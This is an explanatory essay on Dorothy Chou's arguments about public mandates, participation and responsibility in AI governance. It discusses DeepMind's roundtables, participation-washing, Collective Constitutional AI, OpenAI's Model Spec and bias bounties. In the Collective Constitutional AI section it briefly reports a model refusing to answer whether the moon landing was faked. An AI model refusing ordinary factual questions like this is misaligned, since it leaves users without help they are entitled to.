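# Dorothy Chou on public engagement and participation in AI governance

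## Dorothy Chou's work and what she means by public engagement

Dorothy Chou is a policy and communications executive who worked at Google, Dropbox and Uber before joining Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She ran public affairs there, then public engagement, and had become an adviser to the company by June 2026. In interviews and articles, she has argued that companies should not impose AI on society and need what she calls a public mandate, meaning public consent to introduce it. She has also argued that companies should let people whom earlier technologies served badly help shape AI.

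Chou's subject is part of AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company rules that determine how people build and use AI systems. Legislatures write some of those rules, but companies make many of the decisions that matter most in practice, such as when to release a system and who tests it first. The people affected usually have no say in those decisions. Public engagement covers the ways an institution can talk with them, and its value depends on how much influence those conversations have over what the institution decides.

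### Google, Dropbox and Uber

Chou has a degree in international politics from Georgetown University and a master's in practical ethics from Oxford, according to her biography at HRDAG, a human rights research group whose advisory board she joined in April 2026. She spent seven years in policy and communications at Google, where her best-known work was the Transparency Report, a regular count of government requests to hand over data or take down content.

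Google (2010) published the first figures in April 2010 as a "Government Requests tool", covering the second half of 2009. For each country, the company listed how many requests it had received for users' private data and for content removal, and it disclosed how many removal requests it had refused. It did not disclose how often it handed over user data, but promised to do so later. According to The Next Web's *Google Launches ‘Government Request Tool’ To Show Censorship Requests* (2010), American authorities had made 3,580 requests for data and 123 for removal, and Google had complied with about 80% of the removal requests. Later editions added traffic graphs, which showed when a country cut off a Google service, and a section on requests from copyright holders.

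Recent biographies credit Chou with creating the report. An older one at New America, a US think tank, dates from her time at Dropbox and says only that she "helped launch and develop" it. The older wording is safer, because David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, signed the launch post, and the project came out of "20 percent time", the day a week that Google let engineers spend on their own projects, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Google executive discusses internet transparency at Annenberg* (2012). By 2012 Chou was a senior policy analyst, presenting the report in public and urging other companies to publish their own. She had a practical reason to want more reports, since one company's count cannot show how much a government demands of all companies together. In a 2013 talk, which Diamond recorded in *Event Report*, she called Google's report a "numerator without a denominator".

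New America's *Case Study #3* attributes Google's decision to publish reports partly to its experience in China and partly to its wish to reform the US law on police access to online data. LinkedIn, Twitter and Microsoft followed over the next three years. In mid-2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, exposed the agency's surveillance, and customers lost confidence in American internet companies. Within a year almost all the major online services were publishing reports, and phone and cable companies had started to do so. Each new report put pressure on competitors, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had been scoring companies on the practice since 2011. *Mixed traditions*, a journal article on telecoms reporting, counts two technology companies publishing reports in 2012 and 71 in 2020, while Chou's latest biographies put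 the total at nearly 90.

Voluntary transparency reporting became an industry norm once scandal and rivalry had made silence damaging for companies. Such norms can also lapse. Access Now's *Transparency Reporting Index 2025* (2025) describes how X, formerly Twitter, took down every report its previous owners had published since 2011. The index also credits the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires companies to report, with giving the practice new momentum.

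Chou led corporate communications at Dropbox, which was already publishing a report of its own before she arrived. At Uber she worked on policy for consumer protection, safety and self-driving cars, and started a campaign with civil rights leaders that, according to her biography, helped more than 7,000 people with low-level offences find work as drivers. Fortune (2016) described what appears to be the Californian part of the campaign, in which Uber would direct applicants to Proposition 47, a state law that had turned certain felonies into misdemeanours, so that they could apply to have their records reduced. The campaign served Uber's interests as well as the public's because it increased the supply of drivers, so it is little evidence of what Chou could do when those interests conflicted.

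### DeepMind, and a job that changed its name

DeepMind began in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its researchers built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the company now develops Gemini, Google's main family of general-purpose AI models. Chou no longer speaks for the company on policy. Owen Larter now does, as its global head of policy and public affairs. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Owen Larter*, he leads the company's work to shape regulation in the US, the UK and the EU. He also sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI laboratories.

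In 2023 Niki Christoff, a former colleague at Google and Uber, introduced Chou as Head of Public Affairs on the podcast Tech'ed Up's *AI Deep Dive*. By 2024 Chou was leading "Policy & Public Engagement", according to The AI Summit London's *Dorothy Chou*. The notes to Designing with AI's *Dorothy Chou*, an interview from before that year's US presidential election, describe her as leading a Public Engagement Lab. In 2025 she was Director of Public Engagement, still with the Lab, according to SXSW London's *Dorothy Chou*. She held the same title in February 2026, when UCLPartners (2026), a partnership between London researchers and the National Health Service, announced her as its chair. By June its team page, UCLPartners' *Dorothy Chou*, listed her as DeepMind's former director of engagement and now a Strategic Advisor to the company.

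According to Existential Hope's July 2026 podcast page, *How tech can earn public trust*, Chou has run the Public Engagement Lab for nine years, which would date the Lab to 2017 and does not fit this sequence well. DeepMind did start a unit for the social side of AI in October 2017, but it had a different name, and Legassick and Harding (2017), not Chou, announced it in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*. Chou's biographies from 2023 and early 2024 do not mention a lab. The nine years may cover her whole time at DeepMind, or engagement work that only later took the Lab's name.

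Her published record on AI is thin for someone with such a long career: one Guardian article on who bears responsibility for the technology, a few long interviews, two pieces on how to fund science, and some panels. She made most of these statements while employed by DeepMind, and Christoff, who drew out the fullest account of her views on policy work, introduced her as a "good friend". Her biographies list no technical research, and she has no known work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Her claims are about institutions and have to be judged on evidence about them.

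### Engagement, consultation and participation

Public engagement is any organised exchange between an institution and people outside it, so a company that only explains its product is doing it. Consultation goes further, because the institution invites outsiders' opinions, though it keeps the decision. Engagement becomes public participation when outsiders can influence what the institution decides. Chou told Christoff that participation was "a huge, huge problem in tech that we haven't figured out". Much of the difficulty is in telling participation apart from explanation and consultation.

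The classic attempt is Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). It drew on her experience of US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, especially Model Cities, where she had been chief adviser on citizen participation. Arnstein equates participation with citizen power, and considers it an empty ritual when an institution invites people in without redistributing any power. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how far citizens determine the result.

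Suppose a company has built an AI system that advises callers whether to see a doctor based on their symptoms, and plans to open it to everyone in March. On the bottom rung of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation, the company appoints five patients to an advisory board so that it can print their names in the announcement. On the second, therapy, it holds workshops to rid patients of their anxiety about machines. Arnstein counts neither as participation. On the third, informing, the company publishes its test results and answers questions. On the fourth, consultation, it surveys 2,000 patients and reads the replies, but makes the decision itself. On the fifth, placation, two patients get seats on a release board of twelve, where the other ten can outvote them. Arnstein classes these last three rungs as tokenism.

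Patients begin to share the power to decide at the sixth rung, partnership. The company and a patients' organisation make decisions together, under rules that neither can change alone, and the March date stands only if both agree. Under delegated power, patients hold most of the seats. Under citizen control, their organisation runs the service and the engineers work on its terms.

People can influence a decision without having power over it, as one of Arnstein's own cases shows. In Denver, planners thought that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners decided to set up credit institutions instead. This was consultation, the fourth rung, and it changed the plan. If the survey of patients led the company to delay its launch until the system could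 handle regional accents, that would also count as participation in the looser sense of influence. Arnstein would object that nobody could have made the company act on the survey.

In Philadelphia, residents threatened to mobilise a protest against the city's application for federal money. They won five of eleven seats on the policy board and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners and technicians. No plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and settled their objections. Arnstein reports that about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities reached a significant degree of power-sharing, and that angry residents forced the negotiation in all but one of those. The users of a private company's product seldom have a grant they can delay, so her cases give little reason to expect a company to move up Arnstein's ladder unprompted.

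Arnstein also shows how surveys can mislead when people don't know their options. Mothers in poor neighbourhoods kept asking for small playgrounds in studies that never told them free health insurance was possible. A company that asks patients whether they prefer March or June, without mentioning that a nurse could be on the line, will get a clear answer that is just as uninformative. Arnstein acknowledged her scheme's limits, writing that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc.

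Some of what DeepMind has called public engagement is on the informing rung. *Vora, Ankur*, CERN's profile of one of Chou's colleagues, lists the launch of the AlphaFold database and trials of new formats for science communication. The industry roundtables that Chou described in 2023 are closer to consultation.

### Translation, and the "biggest user signal"

Chou told Christoff that, on a good day, people who work in policy are "translating the public interest to the company". She said they also help policymakers and the public work out how the technology can serve them, in a way that "earns and retains people's trust".

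Christoff gave an example from her time at Google. Shortly after the company bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics, she saw an engineer on morning television kicking a robot dog. She called the engineering team, who told her with some pride that the machine could regain its balance. She told them that it did not look nice and that nobody wanted to see it. This is translation of a sort, and engineers probably needed to hear it, but it could only improve the demonstration. The question of whether Google should build such robots never came up. The company also pays the translator, who chooses which complaints to pass on and how forcefully to put them. Chou cheerfully agreed that she and Christoff were "a little biased" about the value of the work.

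Chou sees government as the public's most authoritative voice. She said technology companies have tended to treat it as unimportant, even though voters choose it: "That is literally your biggest user signal." In product work, a user signal is any evidence of what users want, such as clicks or complaints. She thinks government's role is to define the public interest in line with what people want, and that a company has to take part in politics because that is how it listens. She had Uber in mind, and wondered whether it could have worked with the transport sector as a partner.

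The phrase probably works well on engineers, who respect data more readily than they respect officials. But it also understates the law's authority, because a company can't weigh a statute against other considerations and overrule it, as a product team can with a signal.

Chou had already learned at Google that some official signals should be refused. In *More transparency into government requests*, Chou (2012) wrote that each release of data had included demands to remove political speech, which she called alarming. In the six months that her post covered, Google complied with 65% of court orders and 47% of less formal requests, according to 9to5Google. Her stated principle was that companies are not elected and that courts should decide what is legal. By that principle, a company can give a court order more weight than a call from an official. This works less well where officials avoid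 the courts. At Chou's 2013 talk, the researcher Gregory Asmolov described how Russia's security service had contacted the head of the social network VKontakte during an election to have watchdogs' posts removed.

Elections also leave people out. A user in Nairobi may depend on a DeepMind system but has no vote in London, Washington or Brussels, where Larter's team works on the rules. Chatham House (2024) observed that decisions affecting ordinary people are increasingly made in Silicon Valley boardrooms, and that companies' terms of service set norms on privacy and expression for billions of users. It added that states still shape what these companies can do. So Kenya can pass its own laws, but as a smaller market it has less bargaining power.

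Even a vote may give people little influence. Arnstein quotes Adam Walinsky on Bedford-Stuyvesant, a district of New York with 450,000 people that received no urban renewal money in the programme's first fifteen years and needed a lawsuit to win its first member of Congress, in 1968. Its needs were lost among those of eight million other people. The historically excluded groups that Chou wants to bring in are often in this position, so a company that listened only to elected government would miss the people she worries about most. Chou seems to accept this, writing in *20/30 Visions* (2024) that no one institution can do the work alone and that there has to be room for public dialogue as well.

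Lobbying is the harder problem, because if a company helps to write a rule and then takes it as proof of what people want, it is partly relying on its own views. Google opposed two copyright bills before Congress, SOPA and PIPA, and Chou defended its position. In Analysys Mason's *Google DeepMind’s vision*, Jennifer Beroshi of DeepMind's policy staff said that they develop positions and build "a good evidence base" for advocacy. Years after Chou left, Uber went further and backed a California ballot measure that would cap lawyers' fees so that car crash victims keep at least 75% of a settlement, but would also limit what they recover for medical costs. In Axios' *Uber-backed ballot measure sparks car crash payout debate* (2026), critics said the measure could reduce the company's liability as it moves into self-driving cars. A yes vote would show what voters want, but only on a question that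 Uber had framed.

Companies would not solve this by staying silent, since lawmakers need to know how the systems work. Whether everyone else can see what companies tell lawmakers matters more. The legal scholar Ronaldo Lemos said at the 2013 event that figures from the Transparency Report helped win broad support in Brazil for the Marco Civil, a bill on internet users' rights. The bill's opponents could see those figures too. Chou's old report counted governments' requests to Google. A company that took her phrase about user signals seriously could also publish a count of what it had asked governments for and what it got.

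## Public mandate and participation: the argument and the practice

Elections give companies an incomplete picture of what people want, and lobbying can distort it further. Chou proposes creating more places where people can argue about AI. On Tech'ed Up in 2023, she said she expected AI to disrupt industries and the lives of people who work in them. Companies should not impose such a technology on society, she said, so it needs a public mandate. People used to work out their response to changes like this through unions, especially in Europe, and through the media. But unions have declined and the media have changed, leaving few public places for the conversation, and technology companies have not yet learned how to run new ones.

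A public mandate for AI means little if people cannot refuse. Chou did not say who would grant the mandate, how anyone would know that they had, or what a company should do if the public refused. She also doubted that any policymaker would choose to do without AI while other countries went ahead with it. If she is right, the public can negotiate how AI is introduced but cannot reject it altogether. People could still grant or refuse a mandate for each use. A town might accept AI in its hospitals but reject it in its police force, for example, and Chou did want people to discuss where AI should be applied.

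Her point about unions supports a stronger conclusion than she drew, because unions gave workers the power to strike as well as a place to talk. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces participatory methods in technology to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, where researchers shared knowledge about new machines with workers and helped their unions negotiate over them. In the same decades, large American companies used participatory design to make better office products at lower cost, with no requirement that the users who helped also benefit. A company's forum will resemble the American version unless its participants have bargaining power.

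### Serving the margins

DeepMind aims to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Chou asked on the podcast, "if you're not serving the margins, can you really call yourself general?" Her question conflates two meanings of "general", serving everyone and being able to do many things. Google uses the second meaning when it defines AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, regardless of who gets to use it. A system that could practise law and design drugs, but only in English, might well meet that definition and still be useless to someone who speaks only Swahili.

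Chou could correctly reply that understanding Swahili is a cognitive task too, and that some failures to serve people are therefore also gaps in ability. But the definition requires only "most" tasks, so a developer could leave those gaps unfixed and still claim to have met it.

A moment later she made a better argument, which is about fairness and doesn't depend on what "general" means. Companies have often released technology that works for the majority and is "good enough" for everybody else, and the same people have to make do each time. Suppose that five services each fail one person in twenty. All five would fail only about one person in 3.2 million if the failures were random, but one in twenty if they always affected the same people.

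Chou's remedy is to have more diverse people making the decisions. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies in fields such as logistics, agriculture and clinical decision support which suggest that involving frontline users can improve a system's performance and uncover risks its developers missed. That is a reason to involve nurses and farmers, but a more diverse group of executives might not have the same effect.

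### Contrasting data sets

Chou traced many of AI's failures to gaps in data, and her example was the Obsidian Collection, an organisation in Chicago. Its founder, who grew up in a mostly Black community, asked her son to search Google for an incident from her childhood, and he found no trace of it. Where she did find events from her community's past, outsiders had usually told the story. She now works to digitise Black archives around the world and to let Black communities label their own data, so that they decide how to describe the photographs and documents.

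Technology companies tend to avoid such work, Chou said, because it is hard to scale quickly. But she thought a fairly small collection could make a difference. Developers will never have a perfect data set, partly because what society considers acceptable keeps changing. They can start with a reference set, add contrasting ones that fill its gaps, and keep retraining the system. She compared this to how she and Christoff grew up, each starting with one "data set" from her parents and revising it after meeting others.

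Chou is right about the perfect data set, but the comparison with childhood makes using contrasting data sound too easy. A person can stop and reconsider after meeting a new point of view, whereas a few thousand archive pages among billions of others may barely affect a model unless its developers give them extra weight. In that case, the developers decide how much the contrast counts. Chou described no experiment that tested how much contrasting data is enough.

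Communities may also have good reasons to keep their data. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. According to Birhane and colleagues, they then kept the recordings from companies, arguing that any technology built with them should primarily benefit Māori people. The volunteers of Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people working on African languages, shared their work more openly and produced translation benchmarks from English into 39 languages. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could turn such work into products without supporting the people who made it possible. Chou acknowledged that "who gets paid for this" was an open question. Who controls the data is also an open question, because labelling an archive gives a community no say over what a company later builds with it.

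### DeepMind's events, 2018 to 2023

DeepMind had been trying out forums for several years by the time of the interview. In autumn 2018, it held three half-day roundtables with Involve, a British public participation charity, on how to engage the public on the ethics of AI in public services. Members of the public did not take part. According to Involve's *How to Stimulate Effective Public Engagement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers used their contacts to find academics, AI scientists, business leaders, ethicists and engagement specialists interested in the subject. They wanted to bring these people together before going to the public.

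The guests struggled to agree on what engagement was for, and they asked whether anyone should invite the public in "if we aren't listening to them". Involve wondered afterwards whether it had framed the discussions too broadly. The guests recommended asking people about specific uses, such as credit scores or facial recognition, while a product was still in development.

DeepMind engaged the public more directly in the Forum for Ethical AI, a project with the Royal Society of Arts. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project included a citizens' jury, in which members of the public deliberated about decisions made by algorithms.

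The next series went back to experts. Late in 2022, DeepMind and the Aspen Institute, an American non-profit, convened two groups online to discuss how AI could produce fair outcomes. The Aspen Institute's *Leading technology companies, policy organizations, & universities call for AI technologies* (2023) lists participants from Meta, Amazon, Oxford, the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Association of People with Disabilities, among others. The participants agreed that marginalised communities should help define what fair AI is, without undue burdens or tokenism. But in the introduction to the resulting report, the Aspen Institute and DeepMind called it "not feasible" to pause AI until all concerns had been addressed, which would limit a public mandate to conditional approval.

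Nine events followed in 2023, each with a different partner. Google DeepMind's *The Changing Landscape of AI* refers to them all as roundtables, though two were not. Seven partners did hold discussions or contribute reports in that format:

- The British Science Association covered scientific research.
- The Royal Society of Arts covered lifelong learning.
- Chatham House covered data governance.
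- Gro Intelligence covered food security.
- Claypool Consulting covered jobs for disabled people.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University covered risks from the most advanced models.
- The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton covered AI policy.

According to Google DeepMind's *What We Learned*, the other two were a workshop on global governance with the Brookings Institution and an exhibition with the art school Central Saint Martins, whose students spent nine weeks designing and building imagined AI systems.

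Google DeepMind's *Programme Background & Process* lists four questions that guided the programme: how people should build AI, where they should use it, how they should govern it, and who should be accountable for its use. A draft Google DeepMind page, *Genesis of the Project*, adds the question of where AI should not be used.

Much of what participants said agreed with Chou. In Google DeepMind's *Pathways & Ideas*, they called fair data a precondition for fair AI and wanted the people most affected to have a voice and to be recognized and paid for their contributions. For instance, they thought a school planning to use an AI tool should consult students, parents and teachers during its development. Participants found this hard to do at scale. They also thought too much AI expertise sat in private companies. Google DeepMind's *Opportunities & Risks* records warnings against rushing AI into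 systems that were already failing and against relying too heavily on safety tests, which can miss dangers they were not designed to find.

Some findings were less predictable. Google DeepMind reported much excitement about AI among groups that Western debates tend to treat as its likely losers, and noted that some people have valid reasons to withhold their data. In some parts of the world, people worried more about job losses than about safety risks.

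The company was fairly open about the programme's limits. The reading it sent participants beforehand influenced how they framed the discussion. Working with many partners brought in more kinds of expertise but made the results harder to compare. Chatbots and other generative AI dominated many conversations, and participants found it difficult to connect ideas about future governance to the present.

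Eimear Nolan and Rachel Foley, of DeepMind's policy and public engagement staff, wrote the report. Chou appears only in its acknowledgements, so its conclusions are the company's and not necessarily hers.

These events were consultations, mostly about what governments should do. According to the draft page, policymakers often asked DeepMind for advice, including on subjects it knew less well, such as jobs and historically excluded groups. The roundtables helped fill those gaps. The Princeton group sent its recommendations to the US government and the United Nations. DeepMind's partners, organisations with their own networks of experts, led the design of the discussions. This gave outsiders some control over the agenda, but ordinary users had no right to take part.

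DeepMind listed new connections, possible collaborations and plans for further talks among the results of the discussions. It did not name any product, release or research project that it had changed because of them, and no such change is publicly known. The discussions may have influenced the company privately, but the public cannot give a mandate based on influence it never sees.

### Participation-washing

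Ethics-washing is displaying ethical concern to look responsible without changing conduct. The Oxford philosopher Harcourt, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, compares it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of a related practice, "participation-washing", in which an institution involves people to make its plans look legitimate.

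Sloane and colleagues point out that people already take part in building AI, often without knowing it. Drivers who use Google Maps, for example, supply the data for its traffic predictions without pay. Companies also consult people in short projects, which are only for show if the experts ignore what they hear. Sloane and colleagues prefer long partnerships that benefit both sides, but doubt that these suit a business that wants to sell one product everywhere. What a company learns from one community becomes less useful as the product spreads to others. DeepMind's series had the same weakness, as its partner and subject changed each time.

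Interviews inside the industry support some of this. Groves and colleagues spoke to nine people at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They found that participation gave the public no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the laboratories. One interviewee had worked on a project where the team was told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The sample is small, and several companies may have done more than their staff knew. But most interviewees had volunteered because they knew the subject, and even they could describe few examples.

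The interviews also suggest that participation-washing can happen without bad faith. Most of these employees worried about exploiting people and wanted to share power with them, but lacked the time, money or authority to do so. They also had little reason to publish what they tried, because competitors might learn from it.

Birhane and colleagues raise the more basic objection that participation organised by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics". Citizens in a democracy have rights, and those who govern must answer to them. People invited to a company's workshop have no such standing, however well the company treats them. Three of the group worked at DeepMind, and Birhane was an intern there. DeepMind's 2023 report recommends their paper on the challenges of participation but leaves out this conclusion.

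Chou has a reasonable reply. Companies make thousands of design choices that no parliament will debate, and a team that talks to disabled people before building a recruitment tool will probably build a better one. She does not propose to replace elected government with roundtables. Birhane and colleagues themselves want more participation, provided it empowers the people involved. These are good reasons for a company to consult the public if it uses the answers, but they do not show that consultation amounts to public consent.

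### When public input changed a model

In 2023 Anthropic, one of DeepMind's competitors, ran an experiment that let outsiders trace public opinions through to a model's behaviour. It used Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic normally wrote the constitution itself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project instead got one from 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region.

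Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, which left 275. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

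GAC = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. If 95% of one group and 30% of the other agree, it scores only 0.285, even if the first group is so large that most people overall agree.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects, with some justification, that this is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication does stop a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but it protects only people whom the software has placed in a group of their own. A few dozen deaf participants, spread across both groups, could all reject a statement and hardly move its score. This is a problem for Chou's purposes because historically excluded people are often few in number, so a representative sample will contain only a few of them. The researchers also could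 not balance their sample by race because the survey company did not offer that option.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the other in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, and did about as well at mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

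The researchers still made many of the choices. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed any particular principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that such a measure was still missing. Anthropic decided what to ask and what to do with the result. The participants had influence, which nobody can show for the guests at DeepMind's roundtables, but they could not make Anthropic use their constitution.

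OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, a document already in use that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

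OpenAI adopted some of the changes this suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It also published the data. But it was less willing to change the document's highest-ranking rules, and it did not ask participants whether its proposals reflected what they had meant. The company acknowledged that such an automated process might not have enough legitimacy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is still investing in the method.

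Exercises like these remain unusual. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review based on Arnstein's ladder that found most recent research projects on participation only inform or consult people. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), an atlas of such projects, found that the public evidence about them varies widely in quality and may not stay available. *The urban right to AI* (2026) includes Anthropic's experiment among its eight examples, but argues that residents need a say when a city commissions and buys AI for public spaces, as well as a chance to comment afterwards. A company that wants the contract would then have a reason to listen to residents.

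## Who should be responsible for AI, and how it should be regulated

Companies make most decisions about AI without a public customer to satisfy. Chou wants scientists, companies and investors each to accept moral responsibility. On Tech'ed Up, she described an older arrangement in which scientists innovate, companies support them and government regulates, and said "the burden of moral responsibility can't be split that way anymore".

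Her two reasons were that the scientists who build a new technology are the main people who can forecast its effects, and that investors, executives and boards currently change how AI enters society much faster than governments do. These are reasons to expect more of companies, but they don't give companies the right to decide for everyone else. An engineer who finds that a medical system misses heart attacks in women should report it and try to fix it. But engineering expertise doesn't settle whether a hospital should use the system anyway because it halves waiting times.

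### Rawls and the division of labour

Chou attributed the older arrangement to the American philosopher John Rawls and his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which she said most American systems are based on. Most of those systems are much older than the book, and the book doesn't describe the arrangement. Rawls wrote about the "basic structure" of society, meaning the main political and economic institutions and how they distribute rights, duties and advantages. He also argued that individuals have a duty to comply with just institutions where they exist and to help establish them where they do not, at least if the personal burden is not too great.

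Rawls came closer to Chou's version in a later essay, *The Basic Structure as Subject*, which proposed a division of labour between institutions that keep society's background conditions fair and the rules that individuals and associations follow in their own dealings. A company may pursue its own ends, for example, because tax and labour law correct the unfairness that builds up from many separate transactions. But this freedom depends on somebody making the corrections. If the law has not caught up with AI, Rawls's duty to help establish just institutions applies to the people building AI, so Chou could have cited him in support.

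Her argument rests on claims about who understands AI and who can act quickly, so it does not need Rawls. It does need a way to divide responsibility, because people who share it can each blame the others. At a conference covered by Fortune (2024), Terwilliger, a DeepMind director, suggested that developers of general models and developers of applications built on them should have different responsibilities. In the medical example, the model's developer might answer for how well the model understands regional accents, and the application's developer for what the application tells a caller with chest pain. In *Can AI help save the world?*, Chou (2024) asked what recourse people would have when something went wrong, but did not propose any.

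### Markets, company norms and law

Chou took three ways of changing companies' behaviour from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig: markets, norms among companies, and laws that spread good behaviour more widely. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig described a fourth constraint, architecture, which on the internet mostly means code. The law can forbid people to clone a stranger's voice, social norms can make it shameful, and a high price can make it rare, but a program can also be built not to do it. Companies write that code themselves, so Chou's list understates their power by leaving it out.

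For markets, Chou's example was Atomico, a European venture capital firm through which she makes her own investments. When Atomico leads an investment, it puts environmental, social, governance, diversity and inclusion requirements into the term sheet, which sets out the deal's main conditions. Chou hoped that more diverse decision-makers would change how companies release technology and who benefits. She also has a role at Ada Ventures, another venture capital firm, and her SXSW London biography describes her focus as supporting historically excluded founders.

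Investors can use term sheets to shape a young company's habits early, but a founder with several offers can choose an investor who asks for less. The conditions Chou described concern how a company is run, and a well-run company with a diverse board can still sell an inaccurate product. She also wanted investors to ask for accuracy, fairness and the avoidance of harm, which would be more useful but much harder to check. Term sheets do not affect DeepMind, which Google already owns.

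### Paying people to find bias

Chou's proposal for company norms came from computer security. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes how software companies were once at odds with the outside researchers who found flaws in their products. Bug bounties rewarded the researchers, and responsible disclosure gave companies time to fix a flaw before anyone published it. Chou wanted AI companies to pay people to look for bias in the same way, which Twitter had already tried in 2021 with its image-cropping algorithm.

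*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) sets out one way to run such a scheme. A "bias hunter" submits a rule that picks out a group the system serves badly, together with a new model that serves the group better. Suppose a telephone system sends 500 of 10,000 test calls to the wrong department, an error rate of 5%. A hunter finds that 100 of those errors come from just 400 calls, all made by older people with one regional accent. Their error rate is 25%. The hunter's model makes only 40 errors on the same calls, or 10%, so the company uses it for that group and keeps the old model for everyone else:

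Fall in overall error = group's share of calls × fall in group's error = 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.006

The overall error rate falls from 5% to 4.4%. A company that watched only the average could easily miss such a small change, although callers in the group would notice it at once.

The company then has to verify the claim, which is harder than verifying a security flaw. If a hacker can open a customer's account, the company can repeat the steps to confirm the flaw. A claim of bias depends on what people measure. A medical system might miss the same share of seriously ill callers in two groups but send twice as many healthy callers from one of them to hospital, so a hunter would report a bias only if they counted the unnecessary hospital trips. Hunters also need to know who belongs to each group and what the right answer was for each caller. With 40 test calls instead of 400, the apparent bias could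 be chance, and the groups Chou most wants to help are often the smallest.

Bias is also harder to fix than a security flaw. A security patch may take a few lines of code, but improving a model for one accent may require new recordings. Someone who knows from experience that a system fails them, but can't train a model, would have nothing to submit under the 2022 framework. A simpler scheme could pay for the complaint alone and leave the repair to the company.

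Responsible disclosure also works less well for AI bias than for security flaws. Security researchers delay publishing a flaw because criminals could use it. Bias harms people whether or not anyone publishes it, so a delay mostly protects the company. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports two further concerns from research on harm to queer people: companies have a conflict of interest when they run their own bounties, and they have little incentive to use the results. The proposed remedies were community ownership and outside pressure.

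### Laws that set outcomes

Chou feared that legislators would write laws so specific to today's systems that they would be obsolete by the time they took effect. She preferred to agree on goals first, and thought AI that generates text or images should be accurate, fair, grounded in evidence and, if possible, harmless. The US had mostly regulated the internet sector by sector, and she thought AI still needed sector-specific rules. But she also wanted general guardrails, because AI spreads quickly and can entrench or disrupt existing power.

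A law requiring hiring tools to treat equally qualified applicants equally would survive a change of technology, while one requiring developers to remove a list of slurs from training data would soon look dated. But someone would still have to decide who is equally qualified and how large a difference in treatment breaks the law. Companies need those details before they build anything, and courts may take years to supply them. Rules based on outcomes also work worst for rare disasters, because the law is meant to prevent the bad outcome from happening at all. Legislators can avoid some of these problems by setting the goal in law and letting a regulator update the tests.

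In the Guardian in August 2023, Chou called for new institutions, for countries to align their approaches, and for historically excluded groups to take part. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told Axios (2025) that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. Companies can include excluded groups without an international agreement, so the absence of these groups from later proposals is harder to excuse than the lack of such an agreement.

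### "Beta testing" on the public

Chou told Christoff that companies should not beta test AI on the public by releasing an unfinished product and letting users find the faults. She accepted that developers need people to try their systems, but proposed staged release, in which a company tests a system rigorously with many kinds of people before opening it to everyone.

The same conversation contained a good argument against Chou's view. The night before, her mother, a scientist, had tried ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had opened to the public, and found two real faults in one evening. It gave no citations, and it answered differently in Chinese. But most users are not scientists, and Chou's mother worried that they would take the answers as fact. Staged release can catch such faults with less harm if the company, which chooses the early testers, picks people who resemble the eventual users.

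Chou has cited DeepMind's delay of a language model paper as evidence of the company's care. The model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. DeepMind trained it in November and December 2020 and announced it a year later. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, includes an analysis of toxic language and bias. A companion paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), sorts the risks of such systems into six areas so that developers can address them in advance.

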